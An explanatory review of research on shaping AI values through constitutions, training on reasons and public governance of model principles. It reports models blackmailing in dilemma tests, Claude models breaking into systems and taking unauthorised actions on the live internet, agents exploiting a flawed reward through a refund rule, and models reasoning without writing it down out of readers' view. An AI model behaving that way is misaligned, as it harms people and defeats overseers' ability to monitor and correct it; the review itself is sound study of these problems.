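Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it produced the best overall result on a broader, automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

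Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, and their results suggest that the quality of the reasons matters too. When they skipped the final rewriting of the advice, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. The unrewritten answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so the gain must have come from what the rewriting improved, presumably the answers' fit with the constitution. In SIGMA's results, however, more specific sub-rules worked about as well as explanations of values, which complicates the conclusion that reasons matter more.

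The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Few of these resembled the tests, and many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

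Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less hopeful. Lindsey works on the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and they recommend alternatives that did better in their tests. But those tests cover a limited set of situations, mostly on models from 2025, and later events support Lindsey's caution. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic had used these alternatives in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Yet in the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions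 on the live internet. In both cases, safeguards against hacking had been deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The second of these faults resembles that of the household agents, whose strategies were all about finishing the task. The refund rule arose because a model learned to exploit a flawed reward, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent this. Reasons can go wrong in the same way as rules. If a model explained its own refund rule, it might write that customers appreciate refunds, and training on that explanation would spread the mistake.

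Lindsey raises another concern about any safeguard that relies on reading text. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read a model's rules and explanations may therefore see less of what determines its behaviour. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

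### Who would have authority over changes?

Human review and training on reasons both depend on someone having decided what the model should value. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way for the public to take part in that decision and revise it as values change. Their proposal is for models that a country develops for its own use, with Denmark as the example.

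Any citizen could propose a provision or challenge an existing one. A committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would then vote and give each provision one of three labels:

- settled, if the committee reaches agreement;
- contested, if people still disagree after informed discussion;
- underdetermined, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because it depends on which country's law applies.

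A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than facts and divides groups of people, not just individuals. The dispute over whether a model should help with a tobacco company's business plan might well qualify. Keeping the minority's wording would also let people see whether the same group loses every time.

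The committee would hold the real authority. Beltoft and colleagues admit that such public input is close to "tokenism" on a well-known scale of citizen participation, because citizens can raise problems but can't settle them. They also admit that whoever designs the procedure makes value choices that no public process has approved.

The only test of the proposal was a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whom were developers. Malicious citizens either tried to get harmful provisions adopted or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passed if no more than 10% of the adopted provisions were harmful. At least 95% of runs passed with up to 55% of citizens pushing harmful provisions, or up to 80% making false claims of disagreement.

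Much of this robustness comes from assuming that every developer is honest. When at least 75% of citizens were malicious and used a mix of both attacks, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held 50%, and 0% if they held 25%. The simulation can't show what would happen if developers wanted a rule that the public opposed. Every simulated provision also has a correct label, harmful or harmless, but contested provisions in real life would not.

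Even with no malicious citizens, the committee couldn't keep up. It could review 20 items per round, and after 100 rounds it had an average backlog of 465. Reviewing 2,000 principles written by a model would take all 100 rounds, so a public process of this kind could probably handle a clustered constitution but not every principle a model discovers.

### Which safeguards have researchers tried on self-generated principles?

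Direct evidence about self-generated principles comes mainly from the experiments on drift, where deleting bad lines, adding warnings and storing refusals each helped somewhat. Ramji and colleagues recommend human review but do not report testing it.

The clearer rules from He and colleagues fall in between. A model worded them, so they count as self-generated, but it started from rules that people had written and could check the new wording against. Bell and colleagues tested Reflect only on human-written constitutions, and Kutasov and colleagues trained only on material based on one. The simulation of living constitutions contained no actual principles, only provisions with labels.
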